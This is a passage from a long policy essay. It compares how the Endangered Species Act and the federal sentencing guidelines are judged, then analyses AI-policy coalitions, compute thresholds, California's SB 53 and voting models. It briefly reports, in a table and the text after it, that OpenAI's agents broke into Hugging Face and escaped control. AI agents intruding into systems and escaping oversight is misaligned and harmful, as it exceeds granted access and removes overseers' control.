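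| Extinct or possibly extinct, last seen before listing | 71 |
| All others | 1,611 |

The government had formally removed only 11 of the lost species from the list. After those removals and the 39 recoveries, 1,697 of the 1,747 species, or 97%, were still on it. The defenders' figure is based on the four confirmed extinctions, about 0.2% of the total. If the 22 possible extinctions also count as failures, the survival rate falls to 98.5%.

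Critics and defenders of the law mainly disagree about the 1,600 or so species that have neither recovered nor disappeared. Critics say these species show that the law's restrictions almost never end. Defenders answer that recovery takes a long time. One study they cite found that listed birds had been protected for 36 years on average, while the government expected in its recovery plans that they would need 63.

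Many species were also listed too late. Greenwald and colleagues found population estimates for 19 of the 26 species that vanished after listing. Thirteen of these had fewer than 100 individuals when protection began, and eight had fewer than ten. The researchers estimated recovery funding at about 3% of the amount required by federal plans. Inside Climate News' *The Trump Administration Dismisses the Endangered Species List as ‘Hotel California.’* reports that biologists and legal experts also blame slow recoveries on low funding, not the law.

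These explanations are plausible, but the Act's supporters also worry about the low number of recoveries. *Too few, too late* counts 54 in the law's first 48 years and lists late protection and weak incentives for landowners among the possible causes. Some critics think even the official count is too high. Gordon (2023), in *The Endangered Species Act at 50*, accuses the government of falsifying recoveries.

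Officials can also change either measure without helping any species. If the government had added 300 species to the list in 2019, the share that had recovered would have fallen from 2.2% to 1.9%. An official judged by that share has a reason to stop listing species, even though *How many species in the United States warrant consideration for Endangered Species* (Greenwald, Kemppinen and colleagues, 2026) identified 2,204 more that may need protection. An official judged by the survival rate could instead raise it by listing species that were never in much danger.

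### How many extinctions did the Act prevent?

A species that survives on the list might have survived anyway. To estimate how many would have died out without the Act, Greenwald and colleagues used this formula:

expected extinctions = species × risk of extinction per century × share of a century under protection

They used the extinction risk for species that the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) classes as endangered, which earlier researchers had put at 67% over 100 years. Listed species had been protected for 25 years on average, so each would have had a 0.67 × 0.25 = 16.75% chance of dying out in that time without the Act. From this, they estimated that the Act had prevented about 291 extinctions.

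The journal published its reviewers' comments, and one anonymous reviewer was "not convinced of the findings". PeerJ's *Review History* (2019) shows three main objections:

- **The risk.** The IUCN uses numerical criteria such as population size and rate of decline, while the Act's definitions are vague. The reviewer thought the researchers had to test whether the two matched and could not assume it.
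- **The years of protection.** Earlier studies had counted every year since 1973 for every species, including those listed much later. The reviewer wanted a separate calculation for each species.
- **The 71 species last seen before listing.** Some had gone unseen for only a year or so. Unless somebody had searched hard for them around the time of listing, the reviewer saw no good reason to leave them out of the Act's failures.

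The researchers answered the first objection by citing studies showing that listed species tend to match the IUCN's endangered or critically endangered classes. The published paper deals well with the second objection. Its formula multiplies risk by time, so using the average of 25 years gives the same total as adding up the species one by one. With 45 years for every species, the estimate would have been about 520. The researchers answered the third objection by saying that surveys had looked for all 71 species before and after listing. The editor accepted the revised paper without sending it back to the reviewer.

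The risk matters most because the estimate is proportional to it. Dividing the estimate of 291 by the risk of 0.1675 gives about 1,737 species, nearly the whole list. The researchers apparently did not subtract the species that died out despite protection. If they had, they would have needed to start with more species than the list has ever held. The table repeats their calculation with lower risks and subtracts the 26 species lost after listing.

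| Assumed risk over 100 years | Expected extinctions without the Act | Extinctions prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 67% | 291 | 265 |
| 30% | 130 | 104 |
| 10% | 43 | 17 |
| 6% | 26 | 0 |

A risk as low as 6% is hard to believe for species that often had a few hundred individuals left or fewer. The formula may even underestimate extinctions in one respect. If the yearly risk is constant and comes to 67% over a century, the risk over the first 25 years is 1 − 0.33^0.25, or about 24%, which would mean roughly 420 extinctions. The Act has very likely prevented some extinctions, probably dozens at least, but the evidence doesn't support a figure as precise as 291.

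The 17% estimate also conflicts with the better-known 99% figure. If 17% of listed species would have died out by now without the Act, the other 83% would still exist without it, so the Act may have helped them but has not yet saved them from extinction. Even so, the advocacy group announced the study in a press release titled *Endangered Species Act Has Saved 99 Percent of Protected Species From Extinction* (2019).

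Individual cases are more convincing. Scientists thought the yellowfin madtom, a small catfish, was extinct when they first described it in 1969. Searchers then found it in two streams, and the government listed the species in 1977. Officials and a conservation group returned it to parts of its old range, and it now lives in three watersheds. The Act's role is less clear in some other recoveries. The bald eagle, for example, also benefited from a ban on the pesticide DDT that came a year before the Act.

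### Rules that change with the president

Congress has amended the Act over the years. In 1978 it let the interior secretary weigh economic and security impacts when designating a species' critical habitat (U.S. Department of the Interior, *Trump Administration continues to improve endangered species conservation*). The recent policy swings have come from regulations, which a president's appointees can rewrite without a vote in Congress. *USFWS finalizes additional ESA reforms* (Fortozo, 2026) describes two of the three swings in this table.

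| Rule | Before 2017 | First Trump term | Biden | Second Trump term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threatened species automatically get the protections of endangered ones | Adopted for wildlife in 1975 and plants in 1977 | Ended for new listings in 2019 | Restored in 2024 | Ended again in July 2026 |
| Process for leaving land out of critical habitat | Policy issued in 2016 | Replaced by regulations in 2020 | Rescinded in 2022 | Brought back in July 2026 |
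| "Harm" includes serious damage to habitat | In force for decades, and upheld by the Supreme Court in 1995 | No change | No change | Rescinded in July 2026 |

The change to "harm" probably matters most. Developers may now log, mine or drill in a protected animal's habitat as long as they don't kill or injure the animal, according to ABC News' *Trump administration rolls back a key protection for imperiled wildlife* (2026). Officials said they were following a 2024 Supreme Court decision that limited how freely agencies can interpret laws. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Trump Administration Kills Protections for Endangered Wildlife Habitat* (2026) argues that habitat destruction is the greatest threat these species face. The new rule is worse for the Act's original supporters who wanted stable ecosystems than for those who wanted medicines, because a medicinal plant can grow in a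 greenhouse but an ecosystem can't stay stable if loggers remove the forest.

The argument against automatic protection is more about recovery. Two groups that sued over the Biden rule said it kept the same restrictions on landowners even after a species improved from endangered to threatened, so landowners gained nothing by helping the species recover. That is a sensible point about incentives. But without automatic protection, officials must now write separate rules for each newly threatened species, and companies can ask for exemptions while they do.

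Other changes are harder to defend as conservation. In March 2026 the administration exempted oil and gas drilling in the Gulf of Mexico from the Act, after the defense secretary argued that lawsuits threatened energy supplies during the war with Iran. ABC News' *US cancels automatic protections for imperiled animals as critics warn of extinctions* (2026) reports that by mid-July the administration had added no species to the list in Trump's second term, compared with about 60 under Biden and more than 20 in Trump's first term. In September the administration weakened protection against accidental injuries and deaths, according to Common Dreams' *Conservationists Call Trump's Latest Endangered Species Policy 'All-Out War on America's Wildlife'* (2026).

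The Act still has supporters in both parties. Stevenson's *Bipartisan bill would block Trump ESA rule* (2026) reports that Republican Brian Fitzpatrick is sponsoring a House bill against the change to "harm". Price's *Pushback Mounts Against Trump's Attacks on the Endangered Species Act* (2026) describes several lawsuits and a letter of protest from former agency directors of both parties. But a bill on permits for new projects, introduced by two Democratic and two Republican senators, would amend the Act. More than 200 conservation groups oppose it, and the Center for Biological Diversity's *Hundreds of Organizations Oppose Endangered Species Attacks in Permitting Legislation* (2026) warns that it would weaken the duty to use the best available science.

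### Why the sentencing commissioners started from the average

Before 1987, two people who committed the same federal crime could get very different sentences. Judges chose from a wide range, did not have to explain their choice, and rarely faced an appeal over it. A parole board then decided when to release most prisoners, who served 58% of their sentences on average. Congress passed the Sentencing Reform Act in 1984 to change this, after nine years of negotiation between members of both parties. The act created the U.S. Sentencing Commission to write guidelines that judges would have to follow in ordinary cases.

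Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice, worked for the Senate Judiciary Committee during the negotiations and then served on the first commission, as he recalls in *Federal Sentencing Guidelines Revisited* (Breyer, 1998). His fullest account of the commission's choices is *The Federal Sentencing Guidelines and the Key Compromises Upon Which They Rest* (Breyer, 1988).

Some experts wanted the commissioners to base punishment on what offenders deserve, by ranking crimes by seriousness and setting punishments in the same order. If theft is worse than pollution, a thief would get more time than a polluter. But the commissioners disagreed about the ranking, and Breyer thought such a group tends to trade. One member secures harsher sentences for environmental crimes, another secures them for some other offense, and sentences rise overall. He pointed to a draft scale from the District of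 Columbia that rated incest as serious as arson and more serious than assault with a dangerous weapon.

Others wanted to set each sentence by how much crime it would prevent. Research on deterrence offered some general lessons, for example that a medium sentence might deter almost as well as a very long one. But a commission has to make choices such as 40 or 50 months for a particular kind of fraud, and nobody had convincing data on differences that small.

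When Breyer was asked years later why the commission had not simply worked out a rational system, he replied, "we couldn't". Sunstein quotes him as saying that there were "such good arguments all over the place pointing in opposite directions."

So the commissioners mostly started from what judges had been doing. They analyzed 10,000 cases in detail, worked out the typical time served for each kind of crime, and measured how much factors such as a weapon or a larger theft had lengthened it. A judge would use the offense level and the defendant's criminal history to find the sentencing range in a table. In Breyer's example, an armed bank robber at level 23 with one earlier conviction gets 51 to 63 months. Believers in desert and believers in deterrence could both accept that range as about the usual sentence.

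Averaging past sentences also preserves whatever was wrong with them. The commissioners made an exception for white-collar criminals, many of whom had received only probation, and set short prison terms for them. Either theory could support Breyer's reasoning that even a brief stay in prison might deter an executive and seemed fairer compared with the sentences for ordinary theft.

Past practice had much less influence on sentences for drug crime. In 1986 Congress set mandatory minimum sentences of five and ten years based on the weight of the drugs, and the commission built its drug guidelines around them. By 2002 drug trafficking made up about 40% of federal criminal cases, so the compromise on past averages did not determine sentences for the largest group of defendants.

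### What the fifteen-year review measured

In November 2004 the U.S. Sentencing Commission published its own assessment, *Fifteen Years of Guidelines Sentencing*. The commission took its criteria for success from the 1984 act but gave some more attention than others.

| Goal in the 1984 act | How the review treated it |
|---|---|
| Eliminating unwarranted disparity | Measured differences between judges, regions and groups of offenders |
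| Transparency, certainty and fairness | Measured how predictable sentences were and how much time people served |
| Proportionate punishment | Criticized some rules, especially for crack cocaine, but had no overall measure |
| Controlling crime through deterrence, incapacitation and rehabilitation | Left to other research |

The commission had studied reoffending separately, according to a U.S. Sentencing Commission (2004) press release. Such a study can help judges identify people likely to commit another crime. It provides little evidence about deterrence, which also depends on crimes that other people decided not to commit.

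Researchers could measure differences between judges unusually well because many courthouses assign cases at random. Each judge should get a similar mix of cases over time, so if one judge's sentences are longer on average, the likely cause is the judge. Among judges who served both before and after the guidelines took effect, differences in their general severity explained 2.32% of the variation in sentences before and 1.24% after, a drop of nearly half.

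That measure doesn't capture differences in which crimes judges punish most harshly. Suppose one judge gives drug offenders 60 months and fraudsters 20, while another does the reverse. If each hears equal numbers of both, both judges average 40 months, but each defendant's sentence still depends on which judge hears the case. The U.S. Sentencing Commission found that differences of this kind were three to five times as large as differences in general severity. They shrank for most judges, but not among those who had served in both periods.

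The commission also reported that the guidelines' rules explained about 80% of the variation in sentences. Before the guidelines, the facts of the crime and the offender had explained only 30 to 40%. This shows that judges followed the table, which makes sentences easier to predict. It doesn't show that the table is right, because any rule judges had to follow would explain nearly all the variation, even one based on the defendant's birthday.

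The sentencing rule for crack cocaine shows that a rule can be applied uniformly and still be unfair. A crack dealer got the same sentence as someone who dealt 100 times as much powder cocaine. Average prison terms were 115 months for crack and 77 for powder, and more than 80% of crack defendants were Black. The commission concluded that crack's harms could not justify the difference and asked Congress to change the law. Measuring disparity between judges would not have detected this unfairness, because it would exist even if every judge applied the rule identically.

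Some of the disparity had also shifted from judges to prosecutors, who decide what to charge and what to offer in return for a guilty plea. An early study estimated that plea agreements got around the guidelines in 20 to 35% of cases. In a later survey, 43% of chief probation officers said that the facts in plea agreements were complete and accurate half the time or less. The commission had much less data on these bargains than on sentences, so it could measure the improvement in sentencing better than the unfairness in plea bargaining.

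### After the guidelines became advisory

Two months after the review, in January 2005, the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Booker* that a judge could not increase a sentence under mandatory guidelines by relying on facts that no jury had found and the defendant had not admitted. As FindLaw explains, the majority made the guidelines advisory instead of stopping judges from finding such facts. Breyer, who had helped write the guidelines, wrote that part of the decision.

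In *How to End Interbranch Warfare On Criminal Sentencing*, Taylor thought at the time that advisory guidelines might work reasonably well if appeals courts used their power to overturn unreasonable sentences. He worried most that Congress would respond with crude new mandatory minimums. In 2007 the Court decided that appeals courts should largely defer to trial judges, and that trial judges could give a lower sentence because they disagreed with the crack rule. A writer for the Federalist Society, a conservative legal group, complained that "luck-of-the-draw sentencing was back".

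The complaint is about disparity, and reducing disparity was the goal the commission had measured best. Someone who cared more about proportionate punishment could welcome the same decision, because judges no longer had to apply a ratio that the commission itself considered unjustified. Congress cut the ratio to 18 to 1 in 2010. Others had never accepted the guidelines' authority. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued in 2002 that Congress could not constitutionally give a commission the power to make such rules, although the Supreme Court had upheld the arrangement in 1989.

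### Who chose the measure of success

The Endangered Species Act is still in force after 53 years, but what it forbids now depends heavily on who is president. The sentencing guidelines were mandatory for about 17 years, until the Court ruled that this violated the right to a jury trial, which had not been part of the argument between desert and deterrence. Judges still have to consult the guidelines, so Breyer's averages continue to influence sentences.

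Nobody has the authority to settle how to judge the Endangered Species Act. Burgum and the Center for Biological Diversity each chose the purpose that suited their case, and the Act supports both choices. The sentencing law did have an official evaluator, the commission, but it was assessing its own rules. The commission reported its failures on crack and plea bargaining, but it looked most closely at judges' discretion, which the guidelines had been designed to control.

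The headline figures on species protection, 97% and 99%, barely reflect two of Sunstein's three reasons for it. They don't measure whether any ecosystem is more stable or whether a protected plant has led to a drug. People still raise the ecosystem reason in disputes over habitat, where they argue about whole forests as well as single animals.

The loss had worse consequences in sentencing. Paul Hofer, who later helped to write the fifteen-year review, had named control of prison populations as one of the aims of the wider movement for sentencing reform. The review did not assess this aim, and its conclusion mentions harsher sentences when describing the progress made. The typical federal offender's time in prison rose from just under 25 months in 1984 to almost 50 in 2002. About 55,000 people went to federal prison in 2002, so an extra 25 months each comes to roughly 115,000 years, though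 part of the increase came from mandatory minimums and changes in the kinds of crime before the courts. The review does not estimate how much crime those years prevented.

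## Why some of these agreements hold and others break

The Supreme Court made the sentencing guidelines advisory to protect the right to a jury trial, and its decision had little to do with whether they had made sentences fairer. Some AI agreements have also changed for reasons that had little to do with evidence about their results. Britain and the United States gave their testing institutes a narrower purpose after changes of government, and Trump revoked Biden's reporting rule for large training runs when he returned to office. In other cases new evidence did matter, but its effect depended on what the evidence was about.

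### What evidence did to each agreement

If deaths rise on a road with a speed limit, that is evidence about the danger, and it strengthens the case for doing something about speeding. Finding that police radar guns misread speeds is evidence about the measure instead. The road may be as dangerous as anyone thought, but the limit's supporters now have to decide whether to fix the enforcement, change the limit or give up on it.

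| Agreement | What happened | What it was evidence about | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 pause letter | Developers kept training stronger models | The measure | Lapsed without taking effect |
| 2025 list by rival forecasters | METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed | The danger | Policies stay, but one camp dropped a shared forecast |
| Compute thresholds | Training became more efficient, and Anthropic disclosed how little compute most of its 2026 models had used | The measure | State thresholds stay, with proposals to lower or replace them |
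| Government testing institutes | New governments took office | Neither | New purpose, and supporters concerned about bias lost their part |
| California's SB 53 | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and the state said the law required no report | Both | Law stays, and the governor's advisers want to redesign it |
| New York's hiring law | Researchers found few audits, and state auditors found weak enforcement | The measure | Law stays, and the city promised better enforcement |
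| Endangered Species Act | Few listed species recovered and few died out | The measure | Act stays, but presidents keep rewriting its regulations |
| Sentencing guidelines | Judges differed less, but crack sentences remained unfair | The measure | Redesigned as advice, mostly for an unrelated reason |

These cases are not a random sample, and for the newest ones "stays" may only mean that nobody has had time to act.

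Evidence about danger has mostly kept supporters together. After the Hugging Face break-in, people who fear loss of control, people who want to hold companies responsible, and officials worried about hacking all had a reason to want a stronger law. But the big surprises so far have pointed toward more danger. A few quiet years would be a harder test, because some supporters of SB 53 would conclude that the risk was small and others that California had been lucky.

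Evidence about a measure can divide its supporters, because they may want different fixes. After Anthropic's disclosure, some supporters of compute thresholds had reason to want a lower threshold, and others had reason to want chip controls instead. New York's problem was simpler because nearly every supporter of its hiring law would want the city to catch more violations. The city could promise to do that without reopening the question of what the law was for.

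How long a measure lasts also depends on how hard it is to undo. A president can revoke an executive order with a signature, but repealing the Endangered Species Act would require Congress to pass a new law. The Act has lasted 53 years partly because repeal is hard to get through Congress, and only partly because its supporters had strong reasons for it.

Supporters can also withdraw because of something bundled with the measure. In *The Flood*, Leicht describes the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages from Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican. It offered a federal version of the most ambitious state laws on frontier AI, along with more money and power for CAISI. In exchange, it would have overridden many state laws on AI development. Prominent AI safety groups rejected it forcefully. Leicht grants that they might have hoped for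 a better deal but thinks the safety gains were real. The groups still supported testing and disclosure, but they thought the draft gave up too much state authority in return.

### A truce or something firmer

John Rawls distinguished an overlapping consensus from a *modus vivendi*, a truce that lasts only as long as the balance of power does. His example of such a truce was the one between Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century. Both believed that a ruler should uphold the true religion, and they accepted toleration only because neither side could win. In an overlapping consensus, people support a principle for moral reasons of their own and would keep to it even after gaining the upper hand.

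What people do once they have power can show whether an agreement is more than a truce. Testing of AI models for biological and chemical weapons risks continued under both Biden and Trump, so support for it seems to go beyond a truce. Work on bias ended after officials who disliked it took office, so people who had backed the institutes because of that work had at best a truce.

A newer coalition has yet to face this test. On September 15, 2026, left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and former Trump adviser Steve Bannon spoke at the same event in Washington to demand more human control over AI. Curi (2026) reports in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* that the speakers agreed on the need for stronger safeguards but not necessarily on which ones. Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi to pause the development of advanced AI. Bannon wanted to "quarantine" the AI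 industry from the Chinese Communist Party before addressing domestic rules.

The Future of Life Institute, which organized the event, was also behind *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which many of these people had signed. According to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI*, the signers include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, Public Citizen, Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck. The declaration's preamble names threats to national security, civil liberties, childhood, family and faith, so nearly everyone can find a reason to sign. The coalition would probably split first over China, because a government that wanted to pause AI would have to decide almost at once whether to negotiate with Beijing.

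Left and right can cooperate more easily on a narrower request. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that more than two dozen organizations from both sides urged the White House to publish its voluntary framework for AI security. They could do this without agreeing on China policy. The administration was still withholding the framework at the end of October, so every member of the coalition could see that the request had not been met.

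### Sunstein's case for leaving purposes unsettled

Sunstein thinks judges should often decide cases without settling the theory behind them. This helps keep a divided society stable, since it could settle very little if every dispute reopened its deepest disagreements. It also promotes mutual respect, because judges can strike down a death sentence without telling colleagues and citizens who believe in capital punishment that it is barbaric. And the losers, in Sunstein's words, "lose a decision, but not the world", since their theory may still prevail in another case.

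He also thinks that grand theories tend to be too crude. A theory of free speech based only on democracy, for example, will give the wrong answer in cases where something else matters. Leaving the theory open lets the law change as people learn new facts or change their moral views. Judges are also busy, and they have to fit each decision to thousands of earlier ones. Different people wrote those decisions for different reasons, and no single theory will account for them all.

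Sunstein accepts that people can agree on a bad rule. A rule banning people under 20 from working would be unjust and inefficient even if everyone understood and accepted it. He suspects that the sentencing commissioners may have built ignorance or prejudice into their guidelines by copying past practice.

### Does the argument work outside the courtroom?

Sunstein wrote mainly about judges, and he argued in part that they lack the democratic authority to impose a theory on everyone else. Legislators have more of that authority. He says there is "no taboo" on large theories in democratic politics, and that such theories played a part in the New Deal and in the women's and environmental movements. His argument therefore gives legislators less reason than judges to leave a law's purpose unsettled, though it still allows them to do so.

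Stability matters in a legislature too, as does being able to tolerate a loss. Scott Wiener lost SB 1047 to a veto and returned the next year with a bill that became law. But this is less comforting to someone who expects uncontrolled AI to kill everyone. They believe a single lost decision could be fatal, so they have a reason to keep fighting over the deeper question.

Mutual respect is a weaker reason for politicians to stay silent about their aims. Voters have to judge them, and can do that better if they know what a law was supposed to achieve. A senator can explain this without insulting a colleague who voted for the same bill for another reason.

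Whether an agreement stays open to new facts depends on whether somebody has to look at them. New cases reach a court whether or not the judges want to revisit the subject, while a legislature can ignore an outdated law for decades. California partly makes up for this with a yearly review of SB 53's definitions, but the department in charge can only recommend changes.

Anyone regulating AI is short of time, and a legislature may reasonably pass a first law before it has worked out every reason for it. But unlike a judge with a case to decide, a legislature can hold hearings for a year or pass nothing, so haste is a weaker excuse in 2026 than it was in 2023.

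Sunstein's argument fits regulatory agencies worst, because an agency often has to turn the unsettled purpose into a number or a yes-or-no decision. The sentencing commission could start from 10,000 past cases, but Cal OES had no past practice to consult when it had to decide whether escaped agents had "materially increased" catastrophic risk. American agencies must also usually justify their rules with reasons that a court can review, and a statute that names three purposes without ranking them can support almost any reason.

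Requiring agreement on a measure's purpose also has drawbacks. Sunstein notes that legislation comes from compromises among people whose values conflict and who are often self-interested. A legislature that insisted on one agreed purpose before voting might never require anyone to test a model.

### Weaknesses that Stix and Maas foresaw

Stix and Maas proposed such agreements for AI policy in 2021 as a stopgap. They expected people to need deeper debate in the long run, and they admitted that others could dispute their two assumptions, that AI policy was urgent and that the underlying disagreements would not go away soon.

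These agreements could be brittle because they rest on two groups happening to want the same policy at a particular moment, and AI can change quickly enough to end that. For example, a single compute threshold suited people with different aims only while the richest developers ran the largest training runs and those runs produced the most capable models.

People who set aside their reasons for a measure may also not know in advance which question will divide them. In 2023, supporters of Britain's institute could all accept a list of four research areas, but they had not agreed on whether the institute could drop one and still keep its promise.

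Stix and Maas also feared that a quick agreement could cut short a useful conversation. If two groups settle on policy X, they may stop talking before they discover that both would prefer policy Y. This is hard to check because we can't observe what they would have agreed on if they had kept talking. There is some indirect evidence from the *AI 2027* forecasters and their critics, who had argued in public for months and found their common ground only after two members of the rival camps spent two days looking for disagreements.

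The last danger is agreeing only on vague principles. Stix and Maas call this a "worst-of-both-worlds scenario", because people stop debating their differences without getting any policy. The promise of human control in Shenzhen comes close to this. Stix and Maas propose tying every agreement to concrete, practical policies. That helps, but New York's hiring law shows that it may not be enough. The law specifies exactly which ratios an auditor must calculate, but an employer can comply whatever the results are.

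### One measure and several targets

In the 1950s the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen worked out that a government generally needs at least as many independent policy instruments as it has independent targets. An instrument is something the government can set, such as an interest rate or, here, a measure on AI.

Suppose that a measure has a single setting *x*, and that it affects two things people care about:

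first result = *a* × *x*

second result = *b* × *x*

To reach a target *S* for the first result, the government must choose *x* = *S* ÷ *a*. The second result is then *b* × *S* ÷ *a*, which will match the second target only by luck.

Suppose a rule sets how many audits a developer must undergo each year. Each audit finds two serious faults and costs the developer $3 million. Someone trying to prevent catastrophe wants auditors to find six faults, which takes three audits and costs $9 million. Someone worried about competition with China wants developers to pay only $3 million, which buys one audit. No number of audits satisfies both. Adding a second policy, such as a $6 million public subsidy, would satisfy both because the developer would pay $3 million for three audits.

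The rule is less discouraging if supporters have limits instead of exact targets. If one supporter wants at least four faults found and the other will accept costs of up to $10 million, either two or three audits will satisfy both. Many agreements probably begin with such slack. Compute thresholds had some in 2023, but falling costs and better training methods have since removed it. California's revenue test gives the state a second instrument, because it exempts smaller developers from the heaviest duties even if the compute threshold comes down.

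### A majority for the bill but not for any reason

Even a legislature that wanted to declare its purpose might not have one. Legal scholars noticed a version of this problem in courts and named it the doctrinal paradox. In one example, three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breaking a valid contract. The first thinks the contract was valid and the defendant broke it. The second thinks it was valid but the defendant kept to it. The third thinks the defendant broke its terms but it was never valid. Two of the three judges accept each point needed for liability, but only the first accepts both, so the majority would find the defendant not liable.

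A bill with several possible justifications can produce the opposite result. Suppose a legislature has three equal blocs, and each member will vote for mandatory audits if they find at least one of three reasons sound.

| | Audits would help prevent catastrophe | Audits would reduce present harms | Audits would help the country compete | Vote on the bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First bloc | Yes | No | No | For |
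| Second bloc | No | Yes | No | For |
| Third bloc | No | No | Yes | For |
| Whole chamber | No, by two to one | No, by two to one | No, by two to one | For, unanimously |

Although each member is consistent, the chamber as a whole is not, because it has rejected every reason for a bill that it supports unanimously. This problem is not limited to majority voting. In 2002 the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that, on logically connected questions like these, no voting rule can accept every consistent set of individual opinions, treat all voters and all questions alike, and always produce complete and consistent collective answers.

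The order of voting can therefore decide the outcome. The audits pass if this chamber votes on the bill alone, but fail if it votes on the reasons first and allows only a bill with an approved reason to proceed. Legislators can avoid the problem by listing all the reasons and ranking none, much as California did in the findings of SB 53. But an evaluator who later judges the audits by only one reason will use a test that two thirds of the chamber rejected.

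### When different reasons make a bill safer

A bill whose supporters have three different reasons is sometimes more likely to pass than a bill whose supporters all share one, because if one reason turns out to be wrong, the other two groups may still have enough votes to pass it. A simple model shows when this is true. In the model, a bill needs 51 of 100 votes, each reason independently has a 0.3 chance of failing before the vote, and everyone who relied on a failed reason stops supporting the bill.

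| Supporters | What the bill needs | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 51 or more, all with the same reason | That reason stands | 0.70 |
| Blocs of 40, 30 and 30 | Any two reasons stand | 0.78 |
| Blocs of 35, 25 and 15 | The reasons of the two largest blocs both stand | 0.49 |
| Blocs of 35, 25 and 16 | The largest bloc's reason and at least one other stand | 0.64 |

For the blocs of 40, 30 and 30, the chance that exactly two reasons stand is 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, and the chance that all three do is 0.7³ = 0.343, so the bill's chance of passing is about 0.78. With blocs of 35, 25 and 15, the bill has 75 votes, only 24 more than it needs, so it can lose the bloc of 15 but neither of the others. Its chance is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, compared with 0.7 for a bill with only one reason. One more vote in the smallest bloc would raise the chance to 0.64, because the blocs of 35 and 16 would together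 provide the 51 votes needed.

Supporters' different reasons therefore help when a bill can lose a whole bloc and still pass. SB 53 may not have had that margin. It got 45 votes in the California Assembly, where a bill needs 41, so losing a bloc of five could have stopped it, though some members who did not vote might have voted yes instead.

The model also assumes that reasons fail independently. If one event could discredit all three reasons at once, the chance for the blocs of 40, 30 and 30 would fall back to 0.70. Anthropic's disclosure about compute was a partial example, since it weakened the threshold both as a warning of danger and as a way to keep advanced models from rivals.

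Once a bill becomes law, its opponents need a majority to repeal it. Suppose that blocs of 35, 25 and 15 passed the law against 25 opponents, and that any bloc whose reason fails then votes for repeal. If only the bloc of 25 switches, the opponents have 50 votes, one short of a majority. Repeal succeeds only if the largest bloc's reason fails or both of the others do, so the law's chance of surviving is 0.7 × (1 − 0.3²), or about 0.64. Before the vote, the same coalition had only a 0.49 chance of holding enough votes to pass it. This is a reason to pass a law while its supporters still agree, but it also means that a law can stay in force after it has lost the votes it would need to pass.

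### Does joint work favor speculative risks?

Some people who work on present harms doubt that they should join such coalitions. AlgorithmWatch, a European nonprofit that investigates automated decisions, takes both immediate and long-term risks seriously. Its position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), accepts that work on one kind of risk could in theory inform work on the other, but argues that this fails when people rank risks by multiplying a probability by the number of lives at stake.

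In a hypothetical calculation, a 1% chance of losing a trillion future lives counts as 10 billion expected deaths. A harm certain to affect a million people today counts as a million, even if each case is as bad as a death. If the chance of catastrophe were only one in 100,000, there would still be 10 million expected deaths, ten times the present harm. Nobody has reliable evidence for probabilities that small, yet the size of the imagined future determines the result. Loi and his coauthors conclude that one framework is "designed to override the other", and that treating speculative disasters as calculable diverts attention and money from people AI already harms.

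Their paper is more about priorities than alliances, but it implies that each time a consumer group signs a letter that leads with extinction, the group may help persuade officials that extinction is the main issue. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, point out that talk of existential risk also makes AI companies' products sound powerful, so campaigners may help those companies without meaning to. Civil society groups at Britain's AI safety summit in 2023 had a similar concern. In AI Now Institute's *AI Now joins civil society groups in statement calling for regulation*, they urged leaders to give priority to rules on well-established harms, such as software that affects workers' pay or access to benefits.

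The record partly supports this objection. The British and American institutes stopped work on bias or stopped mentioning it, and the 2026 letter to the Senate left safety rules for children's chatbots out of its minimum demands. But the officials who narrowed the institutes' work talked about crime, national security and competition, and the American statement did not mention loss of control. People worried about extinction may have taken some of the attention, but they did not make those decisions.

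Some people on the other side fear the opposite. Anton Leicht, the critic of the safety groups' stance on the federal draft, worries that a popular movement would take up data centers and child safety and drop existential risk from the laws it wins. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* contrasts his view with those of organizers who want a broader coalition. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues that Congress will act on AI regardless, and that the groups that take part will shape the result. John Sherman, who campaigns mainly about extinction, thinks his cause has to take "side roads" through jobs, children and data centers. Existential risk came last among the public's worries about AI in a 2025 poll, so it may get onto the agenda only alongside other issues.

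Both fears could come true in different laws, since a bill about catastrophe can leave out biased hiring and a bill about chatbots and children can leave out catastrophe. Loi and his coauthors see a link between the two concerns, because human rights violations can weaken democracy and a weakened democracy may be unable to coordinate against an existential threat. If so, someone who cares mostly about the distant future has a reason to want action on present harms, though Loi and his coauthors say that longtermists have paid this path much less attention.

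*AI safety can't afford a second cause* argues that climate campaigners had a cause with universal appeal but also spoke out on many other issues, and skeptical conservatives came to see climate policy as part of a left-wing package. It concludes that AI safety advocates should stick to the politics they need, such as compute rules and treaties, and keep quiet about housing or the Middle East. One commenter finds this account of climate politics too simple and points out that about half of the prospective voters for Reform UK, a right-wing party, favor climate action. The essay is less hostile to coalitions than its title suggests, since it calls for each political side to have its own reason to care about AI safety, which is close to what Stix and Maas proposed.

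Bristow and colleagues want the two camps to work together, partly because they already support many of the same policies. They suggest assigning different concerns to separate teams within one institution, and testing disputed claims, including the claim that the camps compete for attention. They also report that some critics would cooperate more readily if safety advocates admitted that AI companies benefit from talk of extinction. These ideas are sensible, but having separate teams doesn't guarantee that every concern will keep being addressed, because a minister can still drop one, as happened at Britain's institute.

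The American midterm elections of November 2026 showed that people with different reasons can at least campaign on the same side. Gage (2026) explains in *The AI Factions* that a spending tracker's "pro-safety" label covered two groups. One wanted binding rules to prevent catastrophe and backed candidates of both parties. Anthropic gave $40 million to the nonprofit at its center. The other group drew on tech workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors, and believed the problem was who controls AI, not the technology itself. Together, the two groups' political committees spent $44.4 million, compared with $27.9 million from the industry's side.

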